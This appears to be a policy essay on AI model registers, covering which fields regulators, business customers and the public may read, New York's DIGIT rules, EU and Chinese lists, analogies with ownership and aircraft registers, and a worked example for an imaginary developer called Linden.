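Governments enforcing a treaty on declarations would face the same difficulty as those running a national register, but with less power to investigate. If a country declared three training runs and its known chips could have completed eight, other governments would want to know how the remaining capacity was used. Officials could demand records from a company in their own country, but they would need an agreed right to inspect in another, and the methods for inspecting without exposing commercial or military secrets are still mostly experimental. Governments could begin by exchanging the registration numbers, compute ranges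 and dates of runs already in their national registers. This would require little new technology, but it would reveal nothing about a country that had no register.

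## Who may read the register

A law that creates a register has to specify who may read it. The regulator needs enough detail to notice a problem and act on it. Business partners, such as a hospital that buys access to a model, need to confirm that the model's entry is current. Governments could exchange entries with each other without publishing them. Everyone else sees only what the register publishes, and rivals and spies can read anything published for researchers and voters.

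The answer can differ from field to field. This is one reasonable starting point:

| Field | Who needs to read it | Why not show more people? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's name | Everyone | No good reason |
| Model's existence | Everyone after release, the regulator before | An unreleased model can reveal a company's plans |
| Owners | The regulator; everyone for those who control the company | Smaller owners may be private individuals |
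| Training compute | The regulator for the exact figure, everyone for a range | Rivals could use the exact figure |
| Data sources | The regulator for the full list, everyone for broad types | Trade secrets |
| Test results | The regulator in full, partners where the results affect their use, everyone in summary | Details may help people misuse the model |
| Security measures | The regulator | A list of defences also shows which ones are missing |
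| Plans for a training run | The regulator | Rivals might speed up their own runs |

Fear of lawsuits is a weaker reason for developers to hide their data sources, because an author whose book a company used unlawfully has a fair claim to know.

### What outsiders could check

Buyers benefit most directly from a public register. McKernon and colleagues point out that American consumers can use public registers to confirm that the government has approved a medicine, find a cheaper equivalent, and learn whether a food might harm their health.

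Researchers could find errors that officials miss. If 20 researchers each had a 5% chance of noticing a false figure, and worked independently, the chance that at least one would notice it is:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

Outsiders can check a registered fact, such as a model's test scores, only if they have something to compare it with. They couldn't check how many tokens a developer had used.

Outsiders can also use a public register to check the regulator. Anyone can search the federal database of clinical trials and see which sponsors are late in posting results. If the database had been closed, the public might never have learned that officials weren't punishing those sponsors. Government auditors can examine a closed register, but they have many other agencies to cover.

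A public entry might also help someone who sues a developer. Suppose a patient suffers harm after a hospital's AI system recommends the wrong dose. The entry could show which version was in use that day and whether the developer already knew about the fault. A court can order a company to hand over confidential records, but the patient's lawyer first needs to know what to ask for. According to National Law Review, private parties can't sue over violations of New York's law. The patient would therefore have to use the entry as evidence in another kind of claim, such as negligence.

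### What secrecy protects

Some facts that look harmless separately reveal a trade secret when combined. Suppose a register publishes a model's training compute, 1.8 × 10^26 operations, and its 50 trillion training tokens, but withholds the number of parameters. A rival can rearrange the formula for training compute:

P ≈ C / (6 × D) = 1.8 × 10^26 / (6 × 5 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^11

The model has about 600 billion active parameters. If the register had listed compute only as "above 10^26", the rival would have learned only that the model had more than about 330 billion. This may not be a very valuable secret, since Meta published the same facts about Llama 3.1, but a registry should consider its fields together before deciding which to publish.

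Secrecy also makes a model harder to steal or sabotage. McKernon and colleagues would withhold the locations of data centres and the identities of people with access to the model, whom thieves and saboteurs could target.

Publishing test results can also be dangerous. If a report says that a model gives useful help with a particular weapon, a would-be attacker learns which model to get, and the prompts used in the test would show how to ask. But a developer can describe the danger without publishing the prompts. OpenAI gave the public no method of attack when it said that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "critical" level for cyber capabilities.

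Announcing future training runs could encourage developers to rush. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled competition between AI teams mathematically and found that the danger rose as teams learned more about each other's abilities. For example, a team that knows it is only slightly behind can see that skipping a few precautions would put it ahead. A simple model is limited evidence about real companies, which also learn about each other from chip orders and new data centres. Still, the public would gain little from knowing when a run will start, so the start date is one of the easier fields to keep confidential.

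A closed register can still leak. In 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. A file describing how every frontier developer protects its weights would be a very attractive target. Even if the public can't read the file, the government still needs to consider whether to collect it at all, or whether inspectors could read it at the developer's office instead.

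### Why Hadfield wants a closed register

Hadfield would let only the government read her register, because it is meant to inform the state. She compares this to tax, where officials see a company's commercial details without making them public. She thinks separate laws can require developers to publish whatever the public needs to know.

The tax comparison is reasonable but incomplete. A tax office can compare a person's return with reports from employers and banks. An AI registry would have fewer independent records to compare with a developer's filing, so it would lose more by excluding outside experts.

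McKernon and colleagues add practical reasons for confidentiality. A closed register would raise fewer legal questions and meet less resistance from developers, so a government could set it up sooner. They also count reduced public scrutiny as an advantage, which is much more doubtful. Scrutiny may slow officials down, but it also makes the register harder to neglect once it exists.

Hadfield herself complains of a "democratic deficit" in AI governance, because companies and industry-led bodies decide how much risk is acceptable with little government oversight. A closed register would give officials more of the information they need to intervene. But if they read an alarming filing and did nothing, voters wouldn't know there had been a decision to make.

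Even a closed register needs a small public part if buyers must check it. The public search page that McKernon and colleagues propose should cover only released models, or a rival could search for likely names to learn what a company was training. The page would also need to show suspensions. A hospital can stop using a suspended model without knowing the reason, but it will make a better decision if it knows whether the fault concerns medical advice or, say, computer code.

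A good argument for starting with a mostly closed register is that officials can publish a confidential file later but can't take back a published one. The risk is that they never publish the confidential files. A law could require part of each entry to become public on a set date, such as two years after the training run ends, unless officials give a specific reason to withhold it.

### What New York will publish

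New York's registration office, DIGIT, must leave each company's three contacts out of its published list of registered developers, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. This is sensible because a fraudster who knew whom to call could pose as a state official.

The law doesn't specify whether the list will include the owners named in the statements. The law excludes only the contact details from the list, so DIGIT could publish the owners or only the company names.

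A company that only hosts, licenses or builds on someone else's model won't be on the list because, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains, it isn't a frontier developer. Such a company might want to read the list before signing a contract, but it would learn only that its supplier had filed. To learn about a particular model, it would have to read the supplier's transparency report.

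The bill text from the New York State Senate has different rules for other documents:

- **Safety frameworks and transparency reports:** developers may remove details from the published versions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each removal as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.
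- **Incident reports:** the state's public-records law doesn't apply to them.
- **Summaries of risks from internal use:** these are also exempt, and DIGIT must try to limit access to staff with authority to see them. It may share them with other government bodies.

The exemption from the public-records law doesn't mention registration statements, so a journalist could request one. The state would need an ordinary reason, such as personal privacy, to withhold parts of it.

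Members of the public can report suspected incidents to DIGIT but won't be able to read the reports that developers file. From 2028, DIGIT must produce an annual report with anonymised totals. Anonymity may be hard to maintain with perhaps ten large developers. If the total were one incident and newspapers had already described an incident at a particular company, readers would probably connect the two. To prevent this, DIGIT might make the report too vague to be useful.

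Infobae reports that New York is also creating a research centre at Binghamton University, which will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. Outside experts such as the centre's staff could check confidential filings too, if the state authorised them and they accepted strict rules about secrecy and conflicts of interest.

DIGIT can also consider additional publication requirements without waiting for a new law. It could start by publishing the names of each developer's released models, which the developer will already have announced.

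### What the EU and China publish

The European Commission must publish its list of general-purpose models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The AI Act sets no deadline for the first list. The Commission had not published one when the notification duty began in August 2025, and it isn't clear that one has appeared since.

A published list would let a buyer check whether the Commission had classified a model as posing systemic risk. It would also let researchers notice omissions. If a model appeared to have been trained with 5 × 10^25 operations but wasn't on the list, they could ask whether the developer had failed to notify the Commission or had persuaded it that the model didn't pose a systemic risk.

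The Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The summary is a compromise between publishing every source and publishing none, so an author may learn that a developer used a large collection of books without learning whether the collection included a particular title.

Most of the EU's database of high-risk systems will be public, but systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go in a restricted section. Only the Commission and certain national authorities can read that section, and providers enter less information in it. Secrecy can stop a smuggler from learning how a border system selects vehicles to search. But people refused asylum have more at stake than most job applicants, and they won't be able to look up the system that helped officials decide. The law could have required each system's purpose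 and the agency using it to be public while keeping secret how the system works.

The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes lists of algorithm filings. The first, released in August 2022, contained 30 filings. The lists identify the company, the product, the type of algorithm and the filing number, and short public descriptions explain what each algorithm does. Lists of generative AI services name the service and the company behind it.

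Those lists help a Chinese business confirm that a chatbot has completed the procedure. They don't include the chatbot's safety assessment, test questions or blocked keywords. Publishing the keywords would help users get around them, but without the test results nobody outside government can tell whether officials judged two companies by the same standard.

### Company owners and aircraft owners

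The EU opened registers of company owners to everyone, but later had to restrict access. A 2018 directive required member countries to let anyone see who ultimately owned a company. Each entry gave the owner's name, month and year of birth, nationality, country of residence and share of the company. Journalists used Luxembourg's register to investigate who owned the country's many holding companies.

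One owner objected that publication would expose him and his family to kidnapping and blackmail. In November 2022, the EU Court of Justice ruled that giving the whole public access seriously interfered with privacy and went further than strictly necessary to fight money laundering. Luxembourg and the Netherlands closed their registers to the public almost immediately.

The court accepted that journalists and campaign groups working against money laundering have a legitimate interest in the information. The EU had opened the registers to everyone partly because "legitimate interest" was hard to define, but the court held that this didn't justify doing so. A 2024 directive gives access to journalists, campaigners and academics working on these crimes, and to people considering a deal with a company. EU countries had until July 2026 to apply those rules.

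Limiting access to people who can show a legitimate interest protects private individuals, but it makes critics prove that they deserve to read the file. An agency that dislikes a journalist could reject the journalist's request or take months to answer it. A law should therefore set a deadline for the agency's answer and allow an appeal.

The ruling concerned personal information, and a model's compute and test results reveal nothing about anyone's private life. It is therefore a weak reason for an EU register to hide a developer's models, though it is a strong reason not to publicly list every individual who owns 5% of the developer.

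Private aircraft owners in the United States can now ask the FAA to withhold their personal details from public view. For years, anyone who saw a tail number could enter it on the FAA's website and find the owner's name and address. Hobbyists combined tail numbers with public flight data to follow the jets of celebrities and business leaders. Congress told the FAA in 2024 to allow owners to make these requests, and the agency began accepting them online in March 2025.

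The FAA still has the details, and the aircraft must still display its number. But other people also used the public information. The agency asked for comments on whether hiding it would make maintenance and safety checks harder, since a company that finds a dangerous part may need to contact everyone who owns one. The FAA could forward the warning without revealing owners' addresses, but its staff would have to do so quickly.

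Publishing owners' details may also have made the aircraft register less informative. An owner who wants privacy can register through a trust or a company, which hides the owner from officials as well as the public. If an AI register published investors' home addresses, some investors would probably do the same. The better rule would be to collect the real owner's name and keep the address confidential.

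### One model, three views

Suppose an imaginary company called Linden releases a model called Linden-3, with the compute and training data from the earlier calculation. It is also planning Linden-4. Its register entry could look like this:

| Field | Regulator | Hospital that buys access | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Name, addresses, three emergency contacts | Name and a contact for safety problems | Name |
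| Model | Linden-3 and all its versions, including two unreleased ones | Released versions and their current status | Released versions and their current status |
| Owners | Two founders with 40% each and an investor with 6% | The two founders | The two founders |
| Compute | 1.8 × 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
| Data | 50 trillion tokens and a list of sources | Broad types, and whether they include patient records | Broad types, such as web pages, books and code |
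| Tests | Full results, including dangerous prompts | Error rates on medical questions | Summary of results and who ran the tests |
| Security | Full description | Date of the latest outside audit | Nothing |
| Next run | Linden-4, 5 × 10^26 operations, starting in October | Nothing | Nothing |

The hospital would log in as a verified customer to see the extra information. The cloud company that rents chips to Linden would instead see confirmation that Linden had registered the October run. This would reveal little, because the cloud company already knows about the booking.

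Suppose Linden discovers that the model sometimes gives adult doses for children. The regulator should receive the full test results, and the public page should warn against using the model for children's prescriptions.

If Linden instead finds a prompt that makes the model help attackers enter hospital networks, the regulator would receive the prompt and the hospitals instructions for protecting themselves. The public page could show that an urgent security update was available, with the details added later. Software companies often handle security flaws this way, and Google's Project Zero team normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details.

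Linden's plans for October could stay confidential until two years after the run. The register could publish a hash of the filing on the day it arrives, so that when the filing became public, anyone could calculate its hash and check that neither Linden nor the officials had altered it. Before filing, Linden would add a long random string to the file, because otherwise a rival could guess likely values for the compute and start date and hash each guess until one matched.
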